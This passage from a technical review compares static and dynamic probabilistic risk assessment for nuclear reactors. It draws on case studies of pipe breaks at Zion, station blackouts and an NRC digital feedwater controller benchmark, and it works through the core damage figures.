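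The crew's deadline for switching to recirculation shows how a small change in the physics can have such a large effect. Dang and Karanki (2014), in *Modeling Operator Actions in Integrated Deterministic-Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, assume that half of crews decide to make the switch within 6 minutes of the alarm and 95% within 12, and that carrying it out takes another 6. They use a lognormal distribution with a long tail of slow crews, so one crew in a hundred takes more than 16 minutes to decide and one in a thousand more than 22. If a different representative break shortened the time available to decide from 22 minutes to 16, the probability of a late switch would therefore rise tenfold.

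Splitting the range into several groups is an obvious improvement. Karanki compares three models of the accident:

| Model | Break sizes | Paths | Core damage frequency, relative to the dynamic result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary static tree | One size, 7 inches | about 7 | 14 |
| Static tree informed by simulation | Three ranges: 2–4.5, 4.5–6.5 and 6.5–8 inches | about 30 | almost 5 |
| Dynamic event tree | Many sizes | about 1,000 | 1 |

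To build the middle model, the analysts ran the dynamic event tree and identified which combinations of equipment and timing led to core damage. They grouped break sizes with similar requirements, used further simulations to set the crew's deadlines, and then calculated the probabilities with ordinary event trees and fault trees. The ordinary tree's original result was higher than the dynamic one, and the middle model closed about 70% of that gap.

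The Paul Scherrer Institute reports a core damage frequency from medium breaks of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year using the informed static tree, and 6 × 10⁻⁷ when the paths of the dynamic tree are added up directly. Both figures rest on the same kind of simulation, so better physics cannot explain the remaining factor of five. It comes from the static tree's bounding assumptions, which apply the most demanding requirement in a group of accidents to every accident in that group. The dynamic tree assigns each simulated accident its own outcome.

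### How one deadline can produce the factor of five

Karanki attributes the higher static results to conservative time limits, which raise the estimated probability of human error. Dang and Karanki's data make it possible to check whether that is enough. They put the frequency of breaks between 2 and 4.5 inches at 2.59 × 10⁻⁴ per year, which is 96% of all medium breaks. For these, the conditional core damage probability is roughly the sum of four terms:

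- 0.00055 that no low-pressure pump works;
- 0.00055 that equipment fails during the switch to recirculation;
- 0.001 that the crew makes a mistake in carrying it out;
- *p*, the probability that the crew decides too late or never.

The first three add up to 0.0021, so the total is 0.0121 if *p* is 0.01 and 0.0022 if *p* is 0.0001, a ratio of 5.5. A static tree that assumes crews have 16 minutes to decide when they really have 29 would overestimate the total by this factor, so one deadline could account for the whole difference.

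With the lower value of *p*, late decisions contribute less than 5% of the risk. Nearly all the rest comes from broken equipment and botched switches, which static PRA handles well. For these breaks, analysts mainly learn from the simulation that crews have plenty of time. An analyst who put that knowledge into a static tree would get almost the same answer. Dang and Karanki used the dynamic tree only to find out how each accident ends. They calculated the probabilities with a conventional PRA model because the pumps share power supplies and can fail from common causes, and these dependencies are awkward to quantify in a dynamic tree.

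Using more and narrower groups should bring the static result closer to the dynamic one, but analysts would have to build and review more trees. On this interpretation, the fivefold difference comes from limiting the model to 30 paths.

### Bounding inside the dynamic tree

The dynamic result similarly depends on how the analyst chooses to divide the crew's response times into intervals. Dang and Karanki assumed that every crew in an interval acted at the end of that interval, except for the slowest group, which they assumed never acted. They compared several ways of setting the boundaries with a reference model of seven intervals.

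For breaks up to 4.5 inches, boundaries at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles gave a core damage frequency 23.5 times the reference value, because the model treated the slowest 5% of crews as never switching to recirculation. Moving the last boundary to the 99.99th percentile removed this error but caused another for breaks between 4.5 and 6.5 inches. The next boundary down was the 95th percentile, so the model treated 5% of crews as taking 29 minutes to decide. That is too late for these larger breaks, and the estimate was 16.7 times too high. Dang and Karanki recommend boundaries at the median, the 95th and the 99.9th percentiles, which worked reasonably well for both groups of breaks.

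These errors are three to five times larger than the difference between the informed static tree and the dynamic one. A reviewer who sees a dynamic estimate below a static one therefore needs to know how the analysts divided time in both. All the errors overstated the risk, as expected when acting later is always worse.

These figures do not represent the real risk at Zion. Dang and Karanki included only some equipment failures and chose representative data for demonstration. They warn that their results do not describe an actual plant. In *Quantification of Dynamic Event Trees*, Karanki and Dang (2016) likewise call their comparison with a conventional event tree case-specific.

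### How far the Zion conclusions changed

Total risk falls by 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which is large relative to this accident's risk but only 2.4% of the NRC's 10⁻⁴ guideline for a whole plant.

The ranking of break sizes also changed. The Paul Scherrer Institute reports that in the static model, the largest breaks were the most likely to lead to core damage once they had occurred, followed by the smallest. In the dynamic model, this conditional probability was about the same for every size, so the bounding had caused most of the differences between sizes. The remaining difference is that small breaks happen much more often.

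A change in the ranking of individual failures is more useful to a plant. In both static models, the crew's switch to recirculation was by far the most important event, measured by the share of the risk that involves it. Karanki found that a common-cause failure of the low-pressure pumps was just as important in the dynamic model. The static models overstated human error, which made the pumps look unimportant. A plant that relied on the static models might spend its money on operator training and neglect pump maintenance.

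The studies do not report a decision that differed between the static and dynamic models, though one could in principle. Suppose a proposed change to the plant raised the risk from medium breaks by the same percentage in both models. If that percentage were between 33% and 167%, the increase in risk would exceed the NRC's 10⁻⁶ limit for its most lenient treatment in the static model but not in the dynamic one.

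Karanki also reports that in breaks of 4.5 to 6.5 inches with only one high-pressure pump working, the core is damaged because the procedures give the crew no cue to begin the rapid cooldown. They would have called for it if all the high-pressure pumps had failed. Partial success thus leads to a worse response than complete failure, which is hard to see in a tree that only models whether injection works. However, in Dang and Karanki's data, the chance of exactly one such pump working is about three in a million per break, so correcting the procedure would hardly change the total.

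### A small break with a modified static tree

Choi and Kim (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Dynamic and Conventional PSA Methods*, tested directly whether a static tree can absorb timing information. They took a 2-inch break in which two times matter, the moment when high-pressure injection starts and the delay before relief valves on the steam generators open to cool the reactor. Simulations showed how long the crew could wait with the valves:

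| Injection starts after | Longest safe valve delay |
|---|---|
| 0–10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 10–20 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 20–30 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 30–40 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 40–48 minutes | 18 minutes |
| More than 48 minutes | None; the core is damaged |

The dynamic version is an event tree with 11 paths, two for each of the first five rows and one for the last. It gave a conditional core damage probability of 3.688 × 10⁻⁴.

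For the static version, Choi and Kim kept a conventional tree with three paths. They fitted a logarithmic curve, *f*(*x*), through the simulation results to separate safe combinations of injection start time, *x*, and valve delay, *y*, from unsafe ones. The probability of failure is the probability that *y* is greater than *f*(*x*). They calculated it by integrating the distributions of both times over the unsafe region, and entered the result in a fault tree. The conditional core damage probability was 3.725 × 10⁻⁴, 1% above the dynamic figure.

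The match may be less close than that. The two core-damage paths in the published static tree, 4.390 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.650 × 10⁻⁵, add up to 4.755 × 10⁻⁴, which is higher than the reported total. Choi and Kim do not explain the discrepancy. Even the higher sum exceeds the dynamic result by only 29%, which is small compared with the differences at Zion.

Close agreement is expected from Siu's argument about shared assumptions, because both models use the same simulations and distributions and differ only in whether they cut time into steps or treat it as continuous. Choi and Kim do not report what an unmodified static tree would have given, so their study cannot show how much difference the timing information made. The static version still needed the plant simulations to produce the curve, but it avoided a larger event tree, and standard PRA software can handle the resulting model.

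The method works well for two uncertain times, because the boundary between safety and damage is then a curve a reviewer can look at. With five or six interacting times, fitting the boundary would take many more simulations, and the method would lose much of its efficiency advantage.

### A dynamic fault tree with more failures in it

Akmali, Plana and Sher, in *Evolving PSA Methodologies*, applied a different technique to the BWRX-300, a small reactor design that relies on natural circulation for emergency cooling. They built a dynamic fault tree with gates for spare parts, dependencies and the order of failures. The tree for the emergency cooling system alone has 154 basic events and 39 dynamic gates.

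According to the study's abstract, core damage becomes significantly more frequent when the analysis includes dynamic factors, but the study's totals suggest the opposite. The dynamic analysis gives a core damage frequency of 1.996 × 10⁻⁸ per year, about a sixth of the 1.23 × 10⁻⁷ from an earlier static PRA. These totals aren't comparable, however, because only the static one includes accidents other than loss of coolant. The study therefore doesn't show whether dynamic modelling raises or lowers the estimate for this reactor.

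Several of their additions would raise the estimated risk, other things being equal. They added failures of valves to open when the accident starts, valve ruptures afterwards, and common-cause failures of valves and heat exchangers. They also raised the failure rates of pipes and heat exchangers after the accident, and made valve failure rates depend on temperature and pressure.

Most of this does not require a dynamic method. Static fault trees routinely include failures to open, ruptures and common-cause failures. Higher failure rates after the accident are only slightly harder to include, since the analyst can use one rate before the break and another after it. A static tree can also handle a rate that changes continuously, if it follows a known course. The probability that a component fails within 24 hours is then 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is its failure rate added up over the 24 hours.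 For example, if a valve's failure rate triples during the first hour and then returns to normal, *H* rises from 24 times the normal hourly rate to 26 times, an increase of about 8%.

The exceptions are the links in the model that involve the order of failures or the effect of one failure on another, but Akmali and colleagues do not report how much these contribute. A fair test would also put the new failures and higher rates into the static tree, so that any remaining difference between the two results would come from order and dependence.

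### When static estimates are conservative

Most comparisons of pipe breaks find that static PRA overestimates the risk. In *Dynamic event trees without success criteria for full spectrum LOCA sequences*, Queral, Gómez-Magán and colleagues (2018) analysed the full range of break sizes in a reactor with three cooling loops and concluded that conventional methods significantly overestimate the frequency of damage. Redondo-Valero and colleagues found that the static analysis of the Russian-designed reactor was similarly conservative. Its standard tree for medium breaks requires high-pressure injection, accumulators and low-pressure injection all to work, but in the simulations a single high-pressure pump was enough for every break from 2 to 8 inches. They corrected this by redrawing the static trees.

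Bounding assumptions are reliably conservative when the outcome worsens in one direction and the analyst assumes the worst end of the range. If later action is always worse, for example, assuming the latest time gives an upper limit. This is no longer reliable when the worst case lies between the extremes. Karanki and colleagues found in their study of the Zion plant that bounding assumptions do not always produce conservative estimates.

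Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN, gives a striking example in *Verifying Consistency of Deterministic and Probabilistic Safety Analyses*. It concerns a small break at a Spanish plant whose high-pressure injection is not working at first. The emergency procedures tell the crew to keep the main coolant pumps running, because moving water helps to cool the core, and to stop them once injection returns. For a 3-inch break, what happens next depends on when the crew does this:

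- Before 900 seconds, the reactor still holds enough water, and the restored injection refills it.
- Between 900 and 1,200 seconds, the water level is low but the pressure is too high for the accumulators to discharge. The fuel overheats.
- After 1,200 seconds, the pressure is low enough for the accumulators, which quickly refill the core.

An analyst who found recovery at 1,300 seconds safe, and assumed that any earlier recovery must be safer, would count the dangerous interval as a success, making the static estimate too low. CSN found that stopping only two of the three coolant pumps kept the fuel below its temperature limit in every case, and proposed changes to the procedures. This is the most actionable of the pipe-break findings for plant staff. It came from simulating many combinations of break size and recovery time, and did not depend on any probabilities. A static PRA team could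 run the same simulations if it thought to test intermediate times.

Such findings may barely affect the total damage frequency. In the same regulator's calculation for a wider range of breaks, about 85% of that frequency came from accidents in which low-pressure injection failed, and these ended in damage regardless of timing.

A static success branch can also be too optimistic because the physics is uncertain. Queral simulated a loss of coolant with the reactor's power raised by 5% and found that some branches with every safety system available still contributed to the core damage frequency. Some branches classed as core damage in the tree had a chance of success. These two errors partly cancel, so the total can look about right even when branches are wrong in both directions. Static estimates are not always cautious for accidents that depend on operators either. For the overfilled steam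 generator, the dynamic estimate was 27 times one of the static ones.

A static estimate that overstates total risk can still understate the effect of a change. For example, a plant might be able to restart a failed pump within ten minutes by using a spare power connection, while its static tree treats any pump that fails to start as permanently lost. If the operator proposes to remove the connection, the real risk rises, but the tree shows no increase because it never included the restart. The NRC's limits for plant changes apply to the increase in risk, so a conservative total does not prevent this error.

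## Station blackout: thousands of simulated accidents against a few dozen branches

A station blackout is the loss of all alternating-current power at a nuclear plant, from both the outside grid and the emergency generators. The earlier example with generators A and B was a simple blackout. After a pipe break, the size of the hole largely determines the crew's deadline, but in a blackout the deadline depends on how long the batteries and a few backup pumps last. Researchers developing dynamic PRA often choose this accident because its outcome depends on which of several timed events happens first. Published comparisons find smaller differences than at Zion, and simple formulas can reproduce a difference of similar size.

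The NRC's *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (2005) covers all 103 U.S. reactors then operating. On average, a reactor lost outside power 0.036 times per year of operation. The probability that its emergency power then failed was 0.0015, and the probability that the plant failed to cope with the resulting blackout was 0.055. Multiplying the three gives a core damage frequency from blackouts of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ per year, about 17% of the study's average total core damage frequency. Dynamic models mostly refine the last factor, the probability of failing to cope.

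### Three time windows

After the reactor shuts down, its fuel still gives off heat, but the electric pumps that normally remove that heat have stopped. Plants then rely on steam-driven pumps, which need only battery power for their controls. When the batteries run out, these pumps stop too, and the water starts to boil away. In a boiling-water reactor, the crew can open relief valves to lower the pressure and then inject water from the fire-fighting system. Otherwise, the core survives only if power returns before too much water boils away.

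Mandelli, Ma and Smith (2015), in *Dynamic and Classical PRA*, compared static and dynamic models of this accident at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Their static tree asks whether relief valves have stuck open, whether the seals of the recirculation pumps are leaking, whether either of two steam-driven injection systems works, and whether the crew lowers the pressure and injects fire water. The answers determine how long the crew has to restore power:

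| Time window | Probability that outside power is still off |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.863 |
| 4 hours | about 0.17 |
| 12 hours | 0.0204 |

The four-hour figure follows from the probabilities of the tree's sequences. All three probabilities lie on one lognormal curve with a median restoration time of about an hour and a half, so the static tree represents a continuous process at a few fixed times.

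The shortest window applies when both steam-driven systems fail, which happens in about 0.37% of blackouts with no stuck valve or leaking seal. Outside power then stays off too long with probability 0.863, and the crew fails to repair a diesel generator in time with probability 0.92. Multiplying the three gives a core damage probability of 0.0030 per blackout. The tree treats power that returns after 31 minutes as too late, whatever the state of the core. If the core could last an hour, the same recovery curve for outside power would give 0.66 instead of 0.863, and the result would fall by about a quarter.

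### Twenty thousand simulated blackouts

For the dynamic analysis, Mandelli and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations with the plant simulator RELAP5-3D. A control program called RAVEN varied the uncertain quantities, including the times at which fire water became available and the crew manually lowered the pressure.

Twenty thousand runs are enough to estimate the total because every run starts with a blackout under way. In the static model, core damage follows roughly 2% of blackouts, so simple random sampling would produce a few hundred examples. It would provide much less information about rare branches. For example, two or more relief valves stick open in about one blackout in 5,000, or about four of the 20,000 runs.

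The original static model had 54 sequences across three linked event trees. Mandelli and colleagues merged these into one tree with 18 sequences for the comparison. The sequences combine three conditions of the relief valves (none, one, or several stuck open), two of high-pressure injection (working or failed), and three ways for the accident to end (fire water, restored power, or neither). A script then assigned each simulation to a branch based on the status of the valves, injection, fire water and power, and counted how many runs in each branch ended safely and how many in core damage. A static branch has only one outcome, so a branch with both kinds of run shows a timing effect that the static tree leaves out.

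Mandelli and colleagues report both similarities and differences between the methods. Seven of the 18 sequences have no counterpart in the original static model, mostly because it does not credit late depressurisation and fire water. Its analysts assumed that if high-pressure injection failed, the crew would not have time to lower the pressure and connect the fire-water system. They also left this option out of the stuck-valve trees to keep them simple.

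The static results put a limit on how much this matters:

| Course of the accident in the static model | Core damage probability per blackout |
|---|---|
| Injection works at first, but there is no fire water and power returns too late | 0.0146 |
| Both injection systems fail and power returns too late | 0.0030 |
| One or more relief valves stick open | 0.0002 |
| Pump seals leak | 0.0114 |
| Total | 0.029 |

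Without the seal leaks, the total is 0.018. The second and third rows make up 18% of that, and they would be eliminated if fire water always arrived in time. So the missing credit can explain only a modest difference between the two methods in the accidents they both cover.

The simulations leave out seal leaks because the leak model was unstable, although these leaks cause about two-fifths of the static core damage probability. The static model handles them with one of the simplified trees that give no credit for fire water, so the comparison omits the accident in which that credit might have made the most difference. With the leaks included, up to half of the static core damage probability comes from accidents in which the model assumes the crew cannot use fire water.

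An analyst can add such a chance to a static tree. Mandelli, Alfonsi and colleagues (2021) later presented algorithms for finding inconsistencies between simulated accidents and a static model's sequences or minimal cut sets. The analyst then corrects the static model by changing a probability or adding a branch.

### Does a power uprate need a dynamic model?

The Idaho comparison was part of a US Department of Energy programme on safety margins at ageing plants. Many owners also want to raise their reactors' output, known as a power uprate. A reactor running at higher power produces more heat after shutdown, which leaves less time before the fuel overheats.

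Mandelli and colleagues ask whether the dynamic approach is worth the effort when standard methods are available. They argue that event trees and fault trees are inadequate for questions about power uprates and ageing because these trees do not model how such changes affect the timing and order of events. In their dynamic model, the analyst raises the reactor's power in the simulator and leaves the probability distributions alone, and the runs automatically reflect the shorter deadlines. In a static model, someone must recalculate the affected probabilities, though Mandelli and colleagues concede that this would take only a few simulator runs.

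A rough static update assumes that a 20% uprate shortens every time window in proportion, so that 30 minutes becomes 25, four hours becomes three hours and 20 minutes, and 12 hours becomes 10. The lognormal curve then gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.22 and 0.031 that outside power is still off at the end of these windows. Most of the core damage in the tree comes from sequences with the four-hour window, so the total rises by about a quarter, excluding seal leaks and before any allowance for diesel repairs. The real increase may well be smaller, since a window that ends when the batteries run flat barely depends on reactor power. A few simulator runs could replace the assumption of proportional shortening with better numbers.

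This update can still miss accidents, because it adjusts only those that the analyst already expects to be sensitive. *A Perspective on the Use of Risk Informed Safety Margin Characterization* (Hess, 2014) describes an Electric Power Research Institute study of a pressurised-water reactor that has lost its feedwater. Analysts sampled uncertain conditions at five power levels, from 100% to 120% of the licensed output. In most cases, raising the power reduced safety margins only slightly. But with one combination of working pumps and valves, core damage went from a negligible possibility to a real one somewhere between 110% and 115%. A static tree that classed this combination as a success would keep doing so unless someone rechecked it at the higher power.

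Finding this cliff edge required simulating many equipment combinations at several power levels, but not necessarily a dynamic PRA. An analyst could simulate each success branch at the new power level, using cautious assumptions, and look for failures.

The same study tested ways to recover the lost margin. For one combination of equipment that the uprate affected badly, either stronger injection pumps or larger relief valves restored the original margin at 120% power. Starting bleed-and-feed cooling earlier was much cheaper but left a significant probability of core damage. An owner can use these results directly to choose between the options. In a related blackout study, Hess and colleagues also tracked outcomes short of core damage, which a tree that ends in either "safe" or "core damage" does not show. For example, using untreated water could corrode the fuel and force the owner to discard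 it.

Even these analysts relied on a static PRA to decide what to simulate. In the blackout study, they selected failures that contributed at least 0.5% of the risk and had large uncertainties, mainly common-cause failures and important crew actions. For a plant assessing a single uprate, updating the static model and rechecking its success branches looks sufficient. The Idaho argument is stronger for an owner who wants to compare many power levels, equipment changes and stages of ageing, because one simulation model can cover them all.

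### Two differences of less than a factor of two

Amirsoltani, Pirouzmand and Nematollahi (2022), in *A comparison of static and dynamic event tree analyses for SBO accident*, studied a blackout at a VVER-1000, a Russian-designed pressurised-water reactor. They used RELAP5 and RAVEN to generate a dynamic event tree with 3,170 scenarios, compared with 33 in the static tree. The dynamic analysis lowered the estimated core damage frequency from 3.61 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ per year, a factor of 1.8, compared with a factor of five at Zion.

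Kim (2023), in *Comparison of event tree/fault tree and convolution approaches*, found a similar ratio without a plant simulator. The study covers blackouts in which the emergency generators fail to start. The plant still has an alternative diesel generator and a steam-driven pump. Kim assumes that the batteries can support the pump for four hours once the alternative diesel is out of action, and that core damage follows an hour after the pump stops. The table shows the conditional core damage probabilities:

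| How the backups fail | Static | Time-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel does not start, then the batteries run flat | 0.0060 | 0.0069 |
| Diesel starts but breaks down, then the batteries run flat | 0.0053 | 0.0021 |
| Pump breaks down while running | 0.0047 | 0.0005 |
| Pump does not start | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.0163 | 0.0095 |

The second row shows the cost of ignoring when the diesel breaks down. Let *N*(*t*) be the probability that power is still off after *t* hours, and *F*(24) the probability that the diesel breaks down within the 24-hour mission. Leaving aside the reliability of the pump, the static model uses

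*F*(24) × *N*(5).

It gives the crew five hours to restore power, as though the diesel had failed at the start. If the diesel actually runs for *t* hours, the crew has *t* + 5. With *f*(*t*) as the probability density of the breakdown time, the time-dependent result is

∫₀²⁰ *f*(*t*) *N*(*t* + 5) d*t*.

The integral stops at 20 hours because the batteries can cover the last four hours of the mission. Kim checked the formulas with 100 million random trials, which gave a total of 0.00955. That many trials are feasible because each one only compares a few random times and does not simulate the reactor.

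Another part of the difference comes from a plain modelling mistake. The static tree uses a 24-hour mission time for the pump, even when its batteries will last only four hours. It therefore counts breakdowns at times when the pump would already have stopped for lack of battery power. Correcting the mission time reduces pump breakdowns' share of the total from 29% to 6%, close to the 5% in the time-dependent model. The total itself falls only from 0.0163 to 0.0142, which is still about 50% too high.

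Similar assumptions could explain much of the VVER-1000 difference, though the similar ratio does not prove it. The static estimate is also sensitive to ordinary input choices. In the NRC study, reducing the diesels' mission time from 24 hours to eight lowered the average blackout risk from 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per year, about the same factor as between the two VVER-1000 models. Using plants' actual reconnection times to outside power raised it to 7.0 × 10⁻⁶. Those times overstate how long restoration must take, because plants often keep running their diesels after outside power returns. A reviewer who sees a factor of 1.8 between a static and a dynamic result should therefore check whether both used the same mission times and recovery data.

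### Could a factor below two change a decision?

The two VVER-1000 estimates differ by 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per year, less than 2% of the NRC's 10⁻⁴ guideline for a plant's total. That difference would hardly ever change a decision that depends on the total, but it could change one about a proposed modification, because the NRC's most lenient band ends at an increase of 10⁻⁶.

Longer diesel maintenance is a realistic example. The NRC study estimates that taking a diesel out of service for 14 days about once every three years would raise the average blackout risk by 31%. If the same percentage applied to the VVER-1000, the increase would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per year in the static model, just outside the lenient band, and 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ in the dynamic one, well inside it. The two models would fall on opposite sides of the band's limit for any proposal that raises blackout risk by between 28% and 51%.

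Crossing it would usually matter little, since the operator would then only have to show a total below 10⁻⁴. The average total in the NRC study was 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, although that excludes fires, earthquakes and accidents during shutdown.

The NRC applies the limit more firmly when an operator has permission to approve certain changes itself. If the calculated risk exceeds the guidelines, the operator cannot treat them as met but may submit more information for NRC review. A factor of 1.8 could then determine whether a change needs NRC approval, which takes time and money. Even so, the cheaper response to a result just over the limit is to correct the mission times and integrate over the recovery times, as Kim did, before building a dynamic model.

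### A common test case

These blackout studies cover different reactors and use different failure data, battery assumptions and static models, so their ratios do not show which dynamic method works best or how much any method would change the result for a given plant. A dynamic result looks more important when it is compared with a crude static tree than with a careful one.

Developers have compared methods on a shared problem before. For example, Döderlein, Ihara and colleagues (2024) tested two dynamic methods on a simplified heat-removal system for a sodium-cooled reactor. But station blackout has no widely used common case, so O'Leary, Nassar and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed one in July 2026, in *Development of a Station Blackout Benchmark Case Study*. They say that without a common case, it is hard to compare the usefulness of dynamic methods or to choose one when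 money is limited.

In the proposed accident, severe weather cuts all alternating-current power to a four-loop pressurised-water reactor. The batteries run flat between two and eight hours later, most likely at around six. Under the assumed distribution, they have a one-in-six chance of failing before four hours, the fixed battery life that Kim used. Outside power and the plant's own generators can return independently at any time.

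The case also links physical conditions to later failures. The leak through the reactor coolant pumps' seals may grow once the coolant reaches boiling conditions, so the benchmark would cover the kind of failure that the Idaho simulations omitted. Hot, pressurised pipes and steam generator tubes can gradually deform and burst, and the probability depends on their whole history of temperature and pressure. If the steam-driven pump does not start automatically, the crew takes a median of about six minutes to diagnose the problem. The crew is then two and a half times as likely to forget to start the pump if the water has fallen close to the top of the fuel, because the model assumes extreme stress.

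O'Leary and colleagues argue that this pump alone would be extremely difficult to represent in a conventional PRA, because it can fail to start, break down, stop when the batteries run out, and restart when power returns. This is plausible for a full treatment, but Kim's formulas already handle the first three behaviors for a simpler plant. The Maryland team also leaves out errors of commission, which are the hardest for static PRA to handle.

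The 2026 proposal defines the events and gives sample probability models but does not yet include risk results. It is meant to compare dynamic methods with each other. Testing whether they are worth their cost would also require an experienced static PRA team to analyse the same accident with the same data and a limited number of simulator runs. The static and dynamic teams would both need to record their hours and report which equipment or crew actions they would recommend improving.

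## A digital feedwater controller: the US regulator tries both methods on software

The station blackout benchmark proposed in 2026 does not include a team using static methods. The NRC came closer to a fair comparison in the 2000s, when it paid two groups of researchers to model the same digital controller, one with dynamic methods and the other with established ones. Nuclear plants were replacing analogue controls with computers, and the NRC had no accepted way to include those computers in a PRA. Both groups built working models, but neither had usable data on how often the software itself fails.

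### Why this controller seemed to need a dynamic model

The controller adjusts a pump and two valves to keep the water level in a pressurised-water reactor's steam generator within 2 inches of a target. The NRC's *A Benchmark Implementation of Two Dynamic Methodologies for the Reliability Modeling*, published in 2009, counts the controller as failed if the level rises more than 30 inches above the target or falls more than 24 inches below it. Either failure normally shuts down the turbine and the reactor.

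A main computer calculates the valve positions and the pump speed, and a backup computer runs alongside it. A watchdog timer monitors a regular signal from each computer and triggers a switch to the backup if the main computer's signal stops. The computers send commands through smaller controllers, one for each valve or pump. If both computers fail, a smaller controller holds its device at the last valid setting if it detects the failure, and otherwise passes on the wrong command.

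A controller that fails by holding its last setting shows why many specialists doubted that a fault tree would be enough. A valve frozen at the right position for 70% power does no harm while the reactor stays at 70%. If power rises, the steam generator boils off more water than it receives and its water level falls, and if power drops, the level rises. The outcome depends on what the software did earlier and what the plant does next, which a fault-tree branch labelled "controller fails" does not include.

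The researchers distinguished interactions between the software and the plant (Type I) from interactions among parts of the digital system (Type II), such as the status signals that the two computers exchange. According to an earlier NRC study, static methods could have significant shortcomings for digital systems with memory, feedback loops, competing tasks or long delays between a fault and its effect. The study ranked two dynamic methods as the most promising, but it used subjective criteria. No method met all its requirements. The NRC's *Dynamic Reliability Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2007) then defined the feedwater controller as a common test case for both methods.

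### Two dynamic models, one working backwards and one forwards

A team led by Ohio State University carried out the dynamic work. Its first method, the dynamic flowgraph methodology, starts from a failure and searches for causes:

1. The analyst describes the system as a network of variables, such as the water level, the steam flow and the condition of the main valve, and gives each a handful of possible values.
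2. Decision tables specify how the variables affect each other, either immediately or one time step later.
3. The analyst chooses an outcome, such as "water level too low", and a program works backwards through the tables to find every combination of earlier conditions that produces it.

These combinations, called prime implicants, are the equivalent of minimal cut sets for variables with more than two values, and they also include when each condition occurs. The search finds every prime implicant the tables allow, but the tables have to be coarse. For a system like this one, the team considered three or four time steps a reasonable limit, and each step in the study lasted eight hours.

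The second method is a Markov model with cell-to-cell mapping. A Markov model consists of a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which depend only on the present state. In this version, each state combines the condition of the plant with the condition of the equipment. The method works forwards:

1. The analyst divides the range of plant variables into cells.
2. A simulator computes where the plant goes from each cell during the next time step, for each condition of the equipment.
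3. The program combines these movements with the probabilities that components fail, and repeats the calculation step by step.

Anything the software stores has to be part of the state, so the number of states grows quickly. The team merged similar equipment conditions to keep the calculation manageable.

Two groups separately applied the methods to a 24-hour manoeuvre in which reactor power rises from 70% to 78% over eight hours, stays there for eight, and returns to 70% over the last eight.

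| Failure | Flowgraph | Markov with cells |
|---|---|---|
| Water too low, during the rise in power | 4.19 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.15 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Water too high, first flowgraph analysis | 3.34 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.40 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Water too high, extended flowgraph analysis | 6.68 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.40 × 10⁻⁴ |

In both models, a stuck main valve was the leading cause of both failures. Their estimates for high water first differed because the flowgraph analysts had considered only faults that occur while power is falling. A valve that sticks during the steady eight hours before then will also overfill the generator later. Including those hours doubled the flowgraph estimate and left a gap of about 11%. The agreement is reassuring about the calculations but is little evidence of the true failure probability, since the two groups worked from the same description of the controller and its failures.

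The forward model also showed that the outcome can depend on small differences in the state of the plant. A valve that sticks during the rise in power normally leads to low water, but if the generator starts with 1% too much feedwater, the same fault leads to high water. Such a small imbalance can matter because power rises by only one percentage point an hour, so the surplus takes about 40 minutes to disappear, and the generator keeps filling until then. The team pointed out that an analyst would need plant records to find out how often such imbalances occur before giving this sequence a probability.

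### What the dynamic results did to the plant's PRA

The team inserted its results into an existing PRA in two main ways. In one, the turbine trips for a reason other than the controller, and the controller then fails when the plant needs feedwater. The sequences involving the digital controller add about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the core damage frequency. That is about 16% of the 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year already contributed by sequences in which the rest of the main feedwater system fails. The added frequency is well within the NRC's most lenient band for plant changes.

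In the other version, the controller's failure starts the accident, and the core-damage sequences add up to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year, more than a hundred times as much. The NRC would not normally consider a proposal that increased core-damage frequency by that much. But the calculation converts a probability per day into a yearly frequency, as if the plant went through the power manoeuvre every day. The result is also not a net increase, because the old analogue controller could fail too and the existing PRA already included losses of feedwater.

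The versions differ because the controller plays a different role in the accident in each, and the static event tree defines that role. In the second version, only the failure frequency passes from the dynamic model to the PRA, so a static model with the same frequency would have produced the same core damage estimate. A further weakness of the first version is that the team used failure probabilities from the high-power manoeuvre as stand-ins, although a plant operates at low power after a turbine trip.

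The team described the contribution to plant risk as modest and its numbers as demonstrations only. It acknowledged that critics of dynamic PRA wanted a "smoking gun", proof that a dynamic model had found an important accident that conventional PRA had missed. The models identified sequences missing from the existing PRA, but that PRA had represented the whole main feedwater system as one event with a failure probability of 0.0029, so almost any detailed model would have added sequences.

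### A traditional model that runs the real software

Brookhaven National Laboratory led the other track. It began with the NRC's *Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods for Digital Systems* (2008), which set out what a good model of a digital system should include and a plan for trying fault trees and a Markov model. The NRC's *Modeling a Digital Feedwater Control System Using Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods* (2009) reported the results.

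Brookhaven's analysts listed the ways small hardware parts can fail, down to the converters that turn electrical signals into numbers. They could not work out the effects of several failures by hand, so they built a program that runs the controller's actual software, introduces failures one after another, and checks whether the controller still works. The Markov model only calculates the probabilities of the sequences that made the controller fail in these runs.

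For a year of operation at full power, the results were as follows:

| Failures in the sequence | Sequences that disable automatic control | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 112 | 0.051 |
| Two | 39,497 | 0.023 |
| Three | 11,972,960 | 0.0052 |
| Total | about 12 million | 0.079 |

This corresponds to 0.083 failures per year, or one every 12 years. Stopping at three failures left out at most another 0.02 of probability. Brookhaven counted every loss of automatic control as a failure, even if an operator could have taken over manually.

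The order of failures mattered. A fault that would disable the controller on its own may do no harm after another fault. For example, a fault in the main computer may be irrelevant once the backup is in charge. This is why Brookhaven dropped the fault tree and kept the Markov model. It did not report how much ignoring order would have changed the total, and single failures account for nearly two-thirds of that total. A simpler calculation that ignored competition between failure modes gave 0.12 per year, about 45% too high.

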